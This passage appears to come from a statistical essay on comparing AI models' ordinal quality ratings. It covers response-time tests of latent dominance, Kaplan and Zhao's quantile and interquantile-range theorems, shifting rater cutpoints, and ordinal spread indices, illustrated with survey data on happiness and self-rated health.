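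When there are only two answers, the test can show either that one group has latent dominance or that it doesn't. Liu and Netzer prove that if a group has latent dominance, its data will always pass, so a failure means that dominance is absent, not merely unproven. They also derive a weaker test for average happiness, in which a group's quick "happy" answers can offset some quick "unhappy" ones. That test requires the stronger assumption that equally quick answers on opposite sides of the cutpoint are equally far from it.

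The response-time method is weaker on scales with more categories. A 3 on a five-point scale has a cutpoint on each side, so moving away from one means moving towards the other, and the time a rater took doesn't show which cutpoint the quality is closer to. Response times can therefore replace the worst-case condition only in the lowest and highest categories. A and B also fail that condition in categories 2, 3 and 4, so timing the raters on the original five-point scale would not have helped.

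### What Liu and Netzer found

In April and May 2022, Liu and Netzer recruited 8,007 Americans through the online platform Mechanical Turk and asked them seven questions about happiness, satisfaction with work and social life, trust, politics, patience and risk. About half chose between two answers, such as "rather happy" and "rather unhappy", and the rest also had a middle option. Liu and Netzer then asked those who chose "rather happy", for example, whether they were "very" or "moderately" happy.

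If the premise is right, people who said "very" in the follow-up should have answered the first question faster. On average, they did in all 28 comparisons, and the difference was significant at the 1% level in 25. Liu and Netzer divided each person's response time by the time that person took to give their marital status, to adjust for some people being faster than others.

The effect is real but not large. By this adjusted measure, people who chose the more extreme follow-up answer had been about 36% faster. When Liu and Netzer compared each person's answers only with that person's other answers, the difference fell to about 10%. According to their appendix, the follow-up answer and the choice of question together explained only about 0.5% of the variation in unadjusted times. About 40% of the data came from participants with suspiciously similar internet addresses. Without those participants,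 23 of the 28 differences remained significant at the 1% level.

The test gave mixed results in the two-answer survey. On satisfaction with work, it did not reject dominance of married over unmarried people at any time limit. On happiness, it did not reject dominance of people with middle incomes over people with low incomes (p = 0.33), but it did reject dominance of people with high incomes over those with middle incomes (p below 0.001). On patience, people over 60 said slightly more often than the middle-aged that they would give up something today for a later benefit. But many of the middle-aged had agreed very quickly, and the test clearly rejected dominance of the older group.

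These p-values test the hypothesis that dominance holds, so a high p-value means that the data did not contradict it. A small study could pass the test because it has too little data to reveal a violation.

In the three-answer survey, all 63 comparisons failed because of the middle category. Liu and Netzer had worked out how follow-up questions could fix this, but only if the chronometric effect also held in the follow-ups, and they found no sign that it did. They suggest that people had already made up their minds while answering the first question.

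### Reasons a quick answer might mislead

*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) sets out a general theory of what response times can identify and discusses where it may be wrong to assume that people answer faster when the answer is clearer. Some people are faster than others. Dividing each person's response time by their time on an easy question corrects for part of this, but not for a group that finds the main question more confusing and the easy one no harder. Problems also differ in complexity. Almost anyone will quickly choose a trip to Paris plus a dollar over the same trip without the dollar, and the speed reflects how simple the choice is, not how much they want the dollar. People may change their approach when they notice that a problem is hard, and then response times need not fall steadily as the answer gets clearer. Some people also answer by instinct while others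 deliberate.

Liu and Netzer show that if random noise affects both groups equally, a group that has dominance will still pass. But the noise can also hide a small violation, so a group without dominance may pass too.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also supports the premise. Benkert and colleagues cite findings that journal editors take longer to decide on papers of borderline quality, and that eBay sellers' response times depend on how they value an offer. In their own test, they used response times to predict what people would choose without a nudge, given only their choices under nudges in opposite directions. The predictions were very accurate, and more so than those of other methods.

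### Response times in AI evaluation

Nobody appears to have applied this test to ratings of AI outputs. The closest work uses response times to learn how strongly people prefer one of two options, usually to train a reward model, which predicts human preferences. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) orders an annotator's comparisons by speed and treats the fastest as the strongest preferences. With simulated response times, this method matched the standard one using 61% to 83% of the data. The paper's language experiments used agreement between annotators, instead of response times, to measure preference strength.

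Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to recover a population's average preference from anonymous choices. They tested this on synthetic data and on real choices between sooner and later rewards, and they note that the standard datasets of preferences between AI outputs don't yet include response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also work with choices between two options. Like Echenique and colleagues, the second paper assumes a particular mathematical model of how people reach a decision. Liu and Netzer's test does not require this assumption.

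AI evaluation would avoid one difficulty that surveys face, because the same people can rate both models and a slow rater would slow down both models' results. But reading time would add a difficulty that may be worse. Participants in Liu and Netzer's two-answer survey took a median of two to four seconds per question, whereas reading a long answer from an AI model can take minutes. If A writes longer answers than B, raters will take longer over A's outputs even when the quality is obvious, and A will seem to have fewer outputs far from the cutpoint. Dividing by a rater's time on an easy question can't correct this, because the delay comes from the output rather than the rater.

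An evaluator could try to reduce the problem by comparing outputs of similar length, or by timing raters only from when they finish reading. The second option would fail if raters made up their minds while reading, as Liu and Netzer suspect their participants did before the follow-up questions. It would therefore be wise to repeat the check on the premise with AI outputs first. The evaluator could ask raters who accept an output whether it is very good or only fairly good, and see whether they had accepted the very good ones faster.

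## Which quantiles of quality can be ranked

Ratings from 1 to 5 can show that model A is better than model B at particular quantiles of quality, but not at every quantile. Kaplan and Zhao prove a theorem that identifies these quantiles from the two models' ordinal CDFs. The theorem assumes nothing about the shape of the latent distributions or the spacing of the cutpoints.

### The theorem and its proof

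Suppose a smaller share of A's ratings than of B's fall in category j or lower, so that F_A(j) < F_B(j). Then A's latent quality is higher at every quantile between those two shares:

Q_A(τ) > Q_B(τ) for every τ in (F_A(j), F_B(j)]

The range excludes its lower end and includes its upper end.

The proof compares both quantiles with the cutpoint c_j. Take any τ in the range. Because τ is larger than F_A(j), less than a share τ of A's outputs lie at or below c_j, so A's τ quantile must be above c_j. Because τ is no larger than F_B(j), at least a share τ of B's outputs lie at or below c_j, so B's τ quantile can't be above it. Therefore

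Q_B(τ) ≤ c_j < Q_A(τ)

For example, 40% of A's outputs and 52% of B's lie at or below the third cutpoint. If we sort 100 typical outputs from each model from worst to best, A's 45th is above the cutpoint and B's 45th is not. We don't need to know where the cutpoint is, as long as it is the same for both models.

The result holds under any increasing transformation of quality, because A's 45th output is still its 45th afterwards and still better than B's 45th. Kaplan and Zhao call this property *equivariance*, meaning that the quantile of the transformed values equals the transformed quantile. Averages don't have it. Suppose one model's outputs have qualities of 1, 6 and 7, while another's are all 5. The second model has the higher average, 5 to 4.67. If we square every number, the first model has the higher average, 28.67 to 25. But the first model has the higher median both before and after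 squaring, 6 to 5 and then 36 to 25.

### Where A is better than B

An easy way to apply the theorem is to sort each model's ratings from worst to best and compare the ratings at the same position. The model with the higher rating at a position also has the higher latent quality there, but if the ratings are equal, the order of the latent qualities is unknown.

| Quantiles | A's rating | B's rating | Better model |
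|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.04 | 1 | 1 | unknown |
| 0.04 to 0.08 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 0.08 to 0.15 | 2 | 2 | unknown |
| 0.15 to 0.23 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 0.23 to 0.40 | 3 | 3 | unknown |
| 0.40 to 0.52 | 4 | 3 | A |
| 0.52 to 0.75 | 4 | 4 | unknown |
| 0.75 to 0.82 | 5 | 4 | A |
| above 0.82 | 5 | 5 | unknown |

A is therefore better for τ in (0.04, 0.08], (0.15, 0.23], (0.40, 0.52] and (0.75, 0.82]. These ranges cover 31% of the distribution, and the ratings can't rank the models in the other 69%. For example, both models get 3s between 0.23 and 0.40, so their order there depends on where those outputs lie within the category.

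Dominance at every quantile is hard to prove because the ranges in which A is better would have to cover everything from 0 to 1 without gaps, which is exactly what the condition F_A(j) ≤ F_B(j−1) requires.

### What a difference in average rating means

A's average rating is 0.31 higher than B's, and A is certain to be better at 31% of quantiles. Sorting each model's ratings doesn't change their average, so the difference between the two averages is the average difference between ratings at the same position. In the table, A's rating is one category higher at 31% of positions and the same at the others, which is why the two numbers match. Kaplan and Zhao don't discuss this connection.

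So the difference in average rating has a meaning that doesn't depend on the distances between categories. It is the share of quantiles at which the ratings establish that A is better or, if each model is better at some quantiles, A's share minus the other model's.

Relabelling changes only the weight of each range in the average, not the ranges themselves. For example, with scores of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the range from 0.04 to 0.08 has twice the weight of each of the others.

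The equality breaks down if the ranges overlap. In the invented pair of models that met the condition for full dominance, the stronger model had 30% of its ratings in the middle category and 70% in the highest, and the weaker had 40% in the lowest and 60% in the middle. The stronger model is better for τ in (0, 0.40] and (0.30, 1], which together cover all quantiles, a total length of 1. But if the categories are numbered 1 to 3, its average is 1.1 higher. The extra 0.1 comes from the quantiles between 0.30 and 0.40, where its rating is two categories higher. Those quantiles count twice in the difference between the averages, which assumes that a two-category gap is worth twice as much as a one-category gap.

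*Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (Manski and Mullahy, 2025) distinguishes between comparing the quantiles of two distributions and finding the quantiles of the individual differences. Ratings analyzed in this way support only the comparison of quantiles between distributions. Two models could have identical distributions of quality and still differ on every prompt, so the 31% is also not the share of prompts on which A gives the better answer.

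### When each model is better somewhere

Neither A nor C has ordinal dominance over the other, so each is better at some quantiles. The table gives the ranges for all three pairs.

| Models | First model is better | Second model is better | First model's average minus second's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.04–0.08, 0.15–0.23, 0.40–0.52, 0.75–0.82 | nowhere for certain | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.04–0.10, 0.15–0.22 | 0.38–0.40, 0.60–0.75 | −0.04 |
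| B and C | 0.08–0.10 | 0.22–0.23, 0.38–0.52, 0.60–0.82 | −0.35 |

A is better than C at 13% of quantiles, all of them low, and C is better than A at 17%, all of them higher. C's lead of 0.04 in average rating is the difference between these two shares. The ranges are more informative than the average because they show that A is better among weaker outputs and C among stronger ones. They also give some evidence that C's quality varies more.

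Economists call it *restricted dominance* when one distribution is ahead of another over only part of the range. Davidson (2006), in *Stochastic Dominance*, gives the example of poverty, where only incomes up to the poverty line matter. An evaluator might similarly care only about how often a model's outputs fall below an acceptable level. If 1s and 2s count as failures, A fails less often than C (15% versus 22%). If 3s also count as failures, C fails less often than A (38% versus 40%). Atkinson (1987), in *On the Measurement of Poverty*, argued that people who measure poverty should be explicit about such judgments, including where they draw the line.

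These failure rates compare the models only at the cutpoints, so they don't show that A is ahead of C at every quality level up to c_2. Showing that would require the worst-case condition to hold in the two lowest categories, and it fails in the lowest because some of A's ratings are 1s.

### The median as a special case

The median is the quantile at τ = 0.5. If one model's median rating is in a higher category than another's, its median latent quality is also higher. A and C have a median rating of 4 and B has a median rating of 3, so A and C have higher median latent quality than B. We can't tell from the ratings whether A's median latent quality is higher than C's.

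In *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019) proposed comparing medians instead of averages to solve Bond and Lang's problem. They noted that normal and logistic curves are symmetric, so each curve's mean equals its median. They concluded that the nine findings Bond and Lang had reversed still hold if researchers interpret them as findings about medians.

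That argument depends on the assumed symmetry. The normal curves fitted to A and C have medians of 0 and 0.25, which would put C ahead. But both medians lie between the third and fourth cutpoints, where the ratings are compatible with either order. Chen and colleagues also developed a regression method that doesn't assume symmetry, and used it to show that the Easterlin paradox still holds in American data.

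The median can also fall outside the part of the distribution where two groups differ. When Kaplan and Zhao compared the mental health of American men in different years, the median always indicated good mental health, so it did not help detect changes among men with poor mental health.

### Choosing a model by one quantile

Low quantiles describe a model's worst outputs. The 0.05 quantile of 1,000 answers is the quality of the 50th worst. That answer gets a 2 for A and a 1 for B and C, so A is the best by this measure. At the 0.70 quantile, C gets a 5 while A and B get 4s, so C is the best.

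In decision theory, Manski proposed in 1988 that a person could pick the option with the highest τ quantile of *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is, instead of the highest average utility. *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) notes that such preferences don't depend on the choice of utility function, because quantiles depend only on order. If A is better than C at the 0.05 quantile, everyone who judges models by that quantile should prefer A, however they measure quality. Kaplan and Zhao add that people who care about different quantiles may reasonably disagree about which option is better.

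The choice of τ expresses how cautious an evaluator is. Manski and Mullahy consider two options whose latent CDFs cross once, at a share p\*. Evaluators with τ below p\* prefer one option, and those with τ above it prefer the other. If the curves of A and C cross only once, they must cross at a share between 0.22 and 0.38, because A is still ahead at 0.22 and C is ahead just above 0.38. The fitted normal curves cross at about 0.34. With a single crossing, an evaluator with a τ of 0.22 or less should choose A, and one with a τ above 0.38 should choose C. The ratings alone can't rule out further crossings, so these choices depend on the single-crossing assumption wherever the ratings leave gaps.

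Judging models by one quantile ignores the rest of the distribution, so two models can tie at the chosen quantile even if one is better at every other. Manski's solution was to break such ties by comparing a second quantile, then a third if necessary. A weighted average of several quantiles, or the average quality of the worst 5% of outputs, has the same problem as the overall average because it depends on the numbers assigned to quality levels.

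### The lowest and highest categories

The most cautious evaluators would choose a very small τ, such as 0.01. But ratings can't show which of the three models has the highest 0.01 quantile, because each model gets 1s for at least the worst 4% of its outputs. Davidson notes that studies of dominance often leave out the tails because there are too few observations there. Collecting more ratings would fix that shortage, but the models' worst outputs would still be tied at 1.

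The ratings also don't rank the best 18% of A's and B's outputs, because both models get 5s above the 0.82 quantile. This unranked part grows as the models get better. If two models get 5s for 80% and 85% of their outputs, the fourth cutpoint ranks them only between the 0.15 and 0.20 quantiles, and no cutpoint ranks them above 0.20. Evaluators call this a *ceiling effect*.

In *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), a study of language models for online mental health counselling, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both received the rating "Good" for 73% of their outputs, so that rating could not separate them. The assessors had also ranked the outputs, and the rankings distinguished between models with the same share of "Good" ratings. The other models' shares ranged from 5% to 39%, and the study concluded that rating categories were generally sufficient for this task.

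A longer scale doesn't necessarily remove the ceiling. Human raters in machine translation often score translations out of 100, yet *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent systems get near-perfect scores, which makes the best ones hard to tell apart. If the translations really are close to perfect, there is little difference in quality for raters to detect on any scale.

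Proietti and colleagues recommend testing the systems on harder texts. They trained a model to predict from a text alone how well systems would translate it. The correlation between its predictions and human scores was 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.22 is the highest value possible for a method that sees only the text. Using the text's length as the predictor gave 0.12, and asking a general language model gave a lower correlation than that.

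The choice of texts can make a large difference. For *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, people assessed the same translation system on the 2024 and 2026 test sets of WMT, an annual translation competition. For widely used languages, the 2024 set was nearly solved and the 2026 set was much harder. The two evaluations took place in different months with somewhat different raters and instructions, but the report argues that this had little effect on how raters marked major errors.

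Harder prompts move outputs down from the top category, so the cutpoints can rank more quantiles. But they also change what the evaluation measures, because a model's distribution of quality depends on the prompts. A may be better than B on difficult texts but not on the easy ones that most users submit.

### What a finer scale gains

Each additional cutpoint may allow the models to be ranked at more quantiles. Suppose raters split the 4s into two categories, and 58% of A's outputs and 67% of B's fell at or below the new cutpoint. A would then also be better at quantiles between 0.58 and 0.67, and the ranked share of the distribution would rise from 31% to 40%. If the figures were instead 62% for A and 59% for B, B would be better between 0.59 and 0.62, which would reveal a crossing that could not be detected on the original scale. In both cases the existing ranges would not change, provided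 that raters kept the old cutpoints in the same places.

We can also work out how fine the scale would have to be. The unranked gap between one range and the next is

A's share of ratings in category j+1 − [F_B(j) − F_A(j)]

For category 4, the gap is 0.35 − 0.12 = 0.23, from 0.52 to 0.75. A category leaves no gap when its share of A's ratings is no larger than A's lead at the cutpoint below it. A's leads over B range from 4 to 12 percentage points, so closing all the gaps in the middle of the distribution would probably take a dozen or more categories. Two models closer in quality would need an even finer scale.

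Kaplan and Zhao's study used 25 categories to compare the mental health of American men in poverty in 2006 and in 2008, during the Great Recession. Estimated mental health was better in 2006 at every quantile from 0.03 to 0.30 and from 0.33 to 0.42, and at some others. The lowest category contained fewer than 1% of the men, so it hid very little of the bottom of the distribution. With all 25 categories, the samples of about 1,100 men in each year were too small to confirm a difference at any quantile with 90% confidence.

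The scale is less purely ordinal than it looks, because its 25 categories came from adding up six answers about how often people had felt sad, nervous, hopeless and so on. Two people can reach the same total with different answers, and which of two people has the higher total can depend on how many points each answer is worth. Adding up separate scores for accuracy and style to get a finer scale creates the same problem. Asking raters for a single score out of 100 avoids it, but raters are less likely to agree on the line between 71 and 72 than on the line between "fair" and "good".

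### If the cutpoints differ

The theorem doesn't actually need the two models to face the same cutpoints. Write c_j for the cutpoints that raters apply to A and c_j + d_j for the ones they apply to B. Kaplan and Zhao's Assumption 2.3 requires only that

d_j ≤ 0 for every j from 1 to J−1

In other words, raters may be more lenient towards B but not stricter. The proof needs one extra step:

Q_B(τ) ≤ c_j + d_j ≤ c_j < Q_A(τ)

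Suppose the third cutpoint is at a quality of 40 for A and 35 for B, which means raters are more lenient with B. Then 52% of B's outputs lie at or below 35, so at least 52% lie at or below 40, compared with 40% of A's. A is still ahead, and the true difference at 40 is at least as large as the ratings suggest.

If raters are stricter with B, the conclusion no longer follows. Suppose B's third cutpoint is 45. Then 52% of its outputs lie at or below 45, but perhaps only 38% lie at or below 40, so B could be the better model at that level despite its lower ratings.

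The proof for each range uses only one cutpoint, so the condition can hold for some ranges and fail for others. The condition also depends on which model we want to show is better. Concluding that A is better than C at low quantiles requires C's first two cutpoints to be no higher than A's, while concluding that C is better at higher quantiles requires A's third and fourth cutpoints to be no higher than C's. Identical cutpoints satisfy both requirements. Whether raters of AI outputs use the same cutpoints for both models depends largely on who rates which model.

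Kaplan and Zhao argue that the assumption is often natural, because people in a worse position tend to lower their standards. They cite Lindeboom and van Doorslaer, who found that older adults were somewhat more inclined to report good health than younger adults with similar physical limitations. A finding that younger people are healthier at some quantile would therefore hold despite this difference in standards.

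### Education and health in the United States

Kaplan and Zhao also applied the theorem to Americans' ratings of their own health in the 2006 National Health Interview Survey, comparing people with any education after secondary school to people with none. The table gives the share of each group at or below each answer.

| Education | Poor | Fair | Good | Very good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.016 | 0.073 | 0.296 | 0.643 |
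| Lower | 0.029 | 0.121 | 0.391 | 0.673 |

The more educated group has ordinal dominance. Its latent health is better at quantiles τ from about 0.02 to 0.03, 0.07 to 0.12, 0.30 to 0.39 and 0.64 to 0.67. Kaplan and Zhao found only slightly narrower ranges after allowing for sampling error, because the samples were large. The unrounded ranges cover 18.6% of the distribution, or 0.186, which equals the difference in average rating if the answers are numbered 1 to 5. Comparing medians would not have shown a difference, because the median answer in both groups is "very good".

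Kaplan and Zhao assumed that both groups used the same cutpoints, but it would be enough to make Assumption 2.3, that the less educated group is no stricter about what counts as good health. One reason to expect this is that poorer people may tolerate health problems that richer people would complain about (*Does reporting behaviour bias the measurement of social inequalities in self-rated health*, a study of Indonesia). *Differential health reporting by education level* (Bago d'Uva, O'Donnell and van Doorslaer, 2008) found that surveys of older Europeans often underestimate differences in health by education because they ignore differences in how education groups report their health. In Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, significant inequalities in four of six areas of health appeared only after adjusting for these reporting differences.

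More recent evidence from Sweden points the other way. Thune, Falk Erhag and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, asked about 3,000 people aged 60 to 85 to rate their own health and the health of four fictional people. Because everyone read descriptions of the same levels of health, differences in how they rated the fictional people reveal differences in cutpoints. University graduates were more likely than the least educated to call the same level of health "good" instead of "fair". After adjusting for this, the study no longer found a significant health advantage for graduates among people with similar illnesses and symptoms. But only 55% of participants ranked the four fictional people in the intended order, so some may have understood the descriptions differently.

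If more educated Americans also had a lower cutpoint between "fair" and "good", Assumption 2.3 would fail there, and the range from 0.07 to 0.12 would be in doubt. The other three ranges depend on different cutpoints. Thune and colleagues found no significant differences by education at the cutpoints between "poor" and "fair" and between "good" and "very good". They could not test the cutpoint between "very good" and "excellent" because the Swedish scale stopped at "very good".

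## Which model's quality varies more

A and C have the same median rating and nearly the same average, but C gets more very low ratings and more 5s. A company that sends every output straight to customers may prefer the steadier model even if the other is slightly better on average.

Someone who asks for ten drafts and keeps the best might want the more variable model, but only if its answers to the same prompt vary in quality. C could instead be excellent at some tasks and poor at others. Ratings pooled over many prompts don't distinguish these cases, and some of the spread may come from inconsistent rating rather than differences in quality.

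An *interquantile range* measures a distribution's spread as the difference between two of its quantiles. Economists often describe income inequality by the 90–10 range, which is the 90th percentile of income minus the 10th. The 70–20 range of a model's quality is Q(0.70) − Q(0.20). Among 100 outputs sorted from worst to best, it is the difference in quality between the 70th and the 20th.

### The theorem and its proof

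Kaplan and Zhao prove that one model has wider interquantile ranges than another, at certain pairs of quantiles, whenever the two ordinal CDFs cross. Their Theorem 2.1 needs two categories, j and a higher one k, at which the models are in opposite orders:

F_A(j) < F_C(j) and F_C(k) < F_A(k)

It then follows that

Q_A(τ_2) − Q_A(τ_1) < Q_C(τ_2) − Q_C(τ_1)

for every τ_1 in (F_A(j), F_C(j)] and every τ_2 in (F_C(k), F_A(k)]. The preprint of the paper misprints the second interval with j in place of k, which would make it empty. The proof uses k.

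If raters use the same cutpoints for both models, the proof only has to combine two quantile rankings. At τ_1, A's quantile is above c_j and C's is not. At τ_2, C's quantile is above c_k and A's is not. Therefore

Q_C(τ_1) ≤ c_j < Q_A(τ_1) ≤ Q_A(τ_2) ≤ c_k < Q_C(τ_2)

A's two quantiles lie between the cutpoints c_j and c_k, so A's range is smaller than c_k − c_j. C's lower quantile is below c_j and its upper quantile is above c_k, so C's range is larger than c_k − c_j.

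The ordinal CDFs of A and C cross once, after category 2. For a single crossing, Kaplan and Zhao's Corollary 2.1 pairs every category before the crossing with every category after it. C's range is therefore wider than A's for any lower τ in (0.04, 0.10] or (0.15, 0.22] paired with any upper τ in (0.38, 0.40] or (0.60, 0.75].

The 70–20 range is one example. A's 20th output gets a 3 and its 70th gets a 4, so both lie between c_2 and c_4. C's 20th output gets a 2 and its 70th gets a 5, so the 20th is no better than c_2 and the 70th is better than c_4.

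### How much of the distribution this covers

You can apply the theorem quickly by comparing the models' sorted ratings at two positions. C has the wider range if its rating is lower than A's at the lower position and higher than A's at the upper position. Otherwise, the ratings don't guarantee that C's range is wider. Kaplan and Zhao don't prove this converse, but it follows because a category can cover any amount of quality.

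The ratings don't determine whether A or C has the wider interquartile (75–25) range, the most familiar measure of spread. Both models get 3s at the 0.25 quantile, but A's output there could lie just above c_2 and C's just below c_3. If the 3s cover a wide enough stretch of quality, A's interquartile range is then wider. The 90–10 range fails for a similar reason, because both models get 5s at the 0.90 quantile.

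The theorem determines whether A or C has the wider range for about 4% of all possible pairs of quantiles. Under the normal curves fitted earlier, C's range would be 59% wider than A's for every pair, but for the other 96% of pairs that conclusion depends on the assumed normal shape.

The theorem doesn't rank A and B, because A ordinally dominates B and so their CDFs never cross. The CDFs of B and C cross after category 1. C's range is wider than B's when the lower quantile level τ is in (0.08, 0.10] and the upper one is in (0.22, 0.23], (0.38, 0.52] or (0.60, 0.82]. The 80–10 range is one example. These comparisons all depend on C having 10% of its ratings in the lowest category and B having 8%.

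If two ordinal CDFs cross more than once, each model can have the wider range in a different part of the distribution. Suppose a fourth model, D, has ordinal CDF values of 0.08, 0.12, 0.48 and 0.80, compared with A's 0.04, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.75. D has more 1s than A, fewer ratings of 2 or below, and more of 3 or below. The theorem applies once to categories 1 and 2 and again to categories 2 and 3:

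| Range | A's ratings at the two quantiles | D's ratings at the two quantiles | Wider range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–6 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | D |
| 45–14 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 3 | A |

So D's quality varies more among its worst outputs, and A's varies more from there to the middle. Neither is more variable throughout.

A single crossing doesn't prove that one model is more variable throughout either. A's responses rated 5 might range from good to superb while C's are all about equally good, and then A would have the wider 95–80 range.

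### If the cutpoints shift

Kaplan and Zhao prove the theorem under a weaker condition than identical cutpoints. With A's cutpoints at c_j and C's at c_j + d_j, as before, Assumption 2.2 requires that

d_j = d for every j from 1 to J−1

Raters may be stricter or more lenient with C, provided that all the cutpoints move by the same amount. The distance between any two cutpoints is then the same for both models, so

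Q_A(τ_2) − Q_A(τ_1) < c_k − c_j = (c_k + d) − (c_j + d) < Q_C(τ_2) − Q_C(τ_1)

So C's 70–20 range is wider even if raters are stricter with C, but then it would be unclear which model's 20th output is better.

But "the same amount" has a meaning only after someone has assigned numbers to quality levels. Kaplan and Zhao state that all their results hold under any increasing transformation of latent quality, because quantiles are equivariant. For interquantile ranges, this is true if the cutpoints are identical. Let h be any increasing transformation. C's two quantiles are still outside the cutpoints afterwards and A's are still inside, so

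h(Q_A(τ_2)) − h(Q_A(τ_1)) < h(c_k) − h(c_j) < h(Q_C(τ_2)) − h(Q_C(τ_1))

The argument fails when the shift is not zero. A's transformed range is smaller than h(c_k) − h(c_j), and C's is larger than h(c_k + d) − h(c_j + d), but these two distances generally differ unless h is linear.

Suppose c_2 and c_4 are at 20 and 60 for A and at 10 and 50 for C. The table gives possible qualities for the 20th and 70th outputs, which match the ratings:

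| | A's 20th | A's 70th | A's range | C's 20th | C's 70th | C's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 21 | 59 | 38 | 9 | 51 | 42 |
| Squared | 441 | 3,481 | 3,040 | 81 | 2,601 | 2,520 |

Squaring keeps all the outputs in the same order, but C has the wider range on the original scale and A has the wider range after squaring. The claim of scale-freedom therefore needs qualifying, because with a constant non-zero shift, the theorem's conclusion is guaranteed only on the scale where the shift is constant, or on a linear rescaling of it.

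With identical cutpoints, the theorem doesn't depend on the scale, but it follows directly from C being worse at one quantile and better at another. The theorem adds to those two rankings only when the cutpoints shift, and then it requires a particular scale.

The two cutpoints don't have to shift by the same amount. On a given scale, it is enough that d_j ≤ d_k, meaning that the cutpoints are at least as far apart for C as for A. For a conclusion that holds on every scale, it is enough that d_j ≤ 0 ≤ d_k. This would hold if raters were more reluctant to give C very low and very high ratings, in which case C's ratings would understate its spread. A nonzero shift common to both cutpoints violates one side of d_j ≤ 0 ≤ d_k.

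Evidence about common shifts comes mainly from health surveys. Lindeboom and van Doorslaer (2004), in *Cut-point shift and index shift in self-reported health*, compared Canadians' ratings of their own health with a more objective health index. They distinguished an "index shift", in which all the cutpoints move by the same amount, from a "cut-point shift", in which they move by different amounts. They found clear evidence of both between age groups and between men and women, but not between groups that differed in income, education or language. Kaplan and Zhao note that these tests assume latent health is normally distributed. That assumption fixes a scale, so the tests can't show that a shift would be constant on any other scale.

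### Health during the Great Recession

Kaplan and Zhao apply the corollary to how American men in poverty rated their own health in 2006 and 2008. The table gives the share of men who chose each answer or a lower one.

| Year | Poor | Fair | Good | Very good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.044 | 0.156 | 0.456 | 0.706 |
| 2008 | 0.049 | 0.166 | 0.449 | 0.671 |

In 2008, during the recession, more men reported poor or fair health, but more also reported excellent health. The two years' cumulative curves cross once, after "fair". 0.16 lies between the two years' cumulative shares at "fair", and 0.70 lies between their cumulative shares at "very good". Kaplan and Zhao therefore estimate that the range between the 0.16 and 0.70 quantiles of latent health was wider in 2008.

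This is only a point estimate. Each year's sample had about 1,100 men, so the one-percentage-point difference at "fair" is smaller than its standard error, which is about 1.6 points if we treat each sample as a simple random sample. The true curves may not cross there.

The result also shows the limit on scale-freedom. Kaplan and Zhao suggest that the increase in "excellent" answers could reflect lower standards in 2008, and point out that the corollary allows for this if all the cutpoints fell by the same amount. But if the cutpoints did fall, the man at the 0.70 quantile in 2008 was not necessarily healthier than the man at that quantile in 2006, and the 2006 range could be wider on another scale.

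### Spread around the median

Allison and Foster proposed the *median-preserving spread* in 2004, before Kaplan and Zhao's theorem, and it became the most popular criterion among economists for comparing the spread of ordinal data. A median-preserving spread moves some of a distribution's members away from the median category, in both directions, without changing which category is the median.

Abul Naga, Stapenhurst and Yalonetzky (2021), in *Inferring Inequality*, give an exact definition. For C to be a median-preserving spread of A, with a shared median category m, they require

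F_C(j) > F_A(j) for every j below m

F_C(j) < F_A(j) for every j from m to J−1

The median must also lie strictly inside category m, so F_C(m−1) must be below 0.5 and F_C(m) above it. In other words, the ordinal CDFs must cross exactly at the median.

A and C share a median category of 4, but they don't meet this definition because their curves cross one category too early. C has more very bad outputs than A, but 38% of its ratings are 3 or lower, compared with 40% of A's. Moving A's ratings away from the median is therefore not enough to produce C's. If raters had given 3s instead of 4s to another 3% of C's outputs, C would have been a median-preserving spread of A.

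Kaplan and Zhao's corollary applies more widely because the single crossing can be anywhere. It ranks some ranges for A and C as they stand, and for B and C, whose median categories differ. It also connects the older criterion to latent quality. A median-preserving spread always involves a single crossing, so the more spread-out distribution has wider latent ranges at the quantiles the corollary identifies.

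The older criterion often gives no answer. Jenkins (2019), in *Inequality Comparisons with Ordinal Data*, compared life satisfaction in six countries on a scale from 1 to 10. Of the 15 pairs, only New Zealand and Canada met the criterion, with New Zealand more spread out. In eight pairs, one country had ordinal dominance, which rules out a median-preserving spread. South Africa's median was 7 and every other country's was 8, so none of South Africa's pairs could meet the criterion.

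### Summarizing spread in one number

An index of spread always gives an answer, but it requires further assumptions. The standard deviation is the most common choice, but Jenkins (2020), in *Comparing distributions of ordinal data*, considers it inappropriate for ordinal ratings because it depends on the numbers assigned to the categories.

How much the choice of scores matters depends on which models are compared. With scores of 1 to 5, the standard deviation is 1.09 for A and 1.17 for B. With scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, it is 1.81 for A and 1.77 for B, so the order reverses. The order of A and C is much harder to reverse. C's standard deviation is 1.36 with scores of 1 to 5, and if the other three steps are equal, A's becomes larger than C's only when the step from 3 to 4 is more than 63 times as large as each of them. Whichever scores are used, the standard deviation of the ratings ignores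 differences in quality within a category.

Jenkins describes two families of indices for ordinal data. One measures polarization around the median. It includes the *average jump index*, which is the average number of categories between a rating and the median, divided by its maximum possible value. The other, due to Cowell and Flachaire, measures inequality using each person's "status", the share of people who gave the same answer or a lower one. Inequality is greater when statuses are further below 1. Jenkins added an index to this second family.

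The table shows one index from each family for the three models and for two extreme cases. The polarized model gets only 1s and 5s, in equal numbers, and the even model gets each rating equally often.

| Measure | A | B | C | Polarized model | Even model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (scores 1 to 5) | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Average jump index | 0.42 | 0.485 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.60 |
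| Jenkins's status index | 0.536 | 0.546 | 0.557 | 0.375 | 0.560 |

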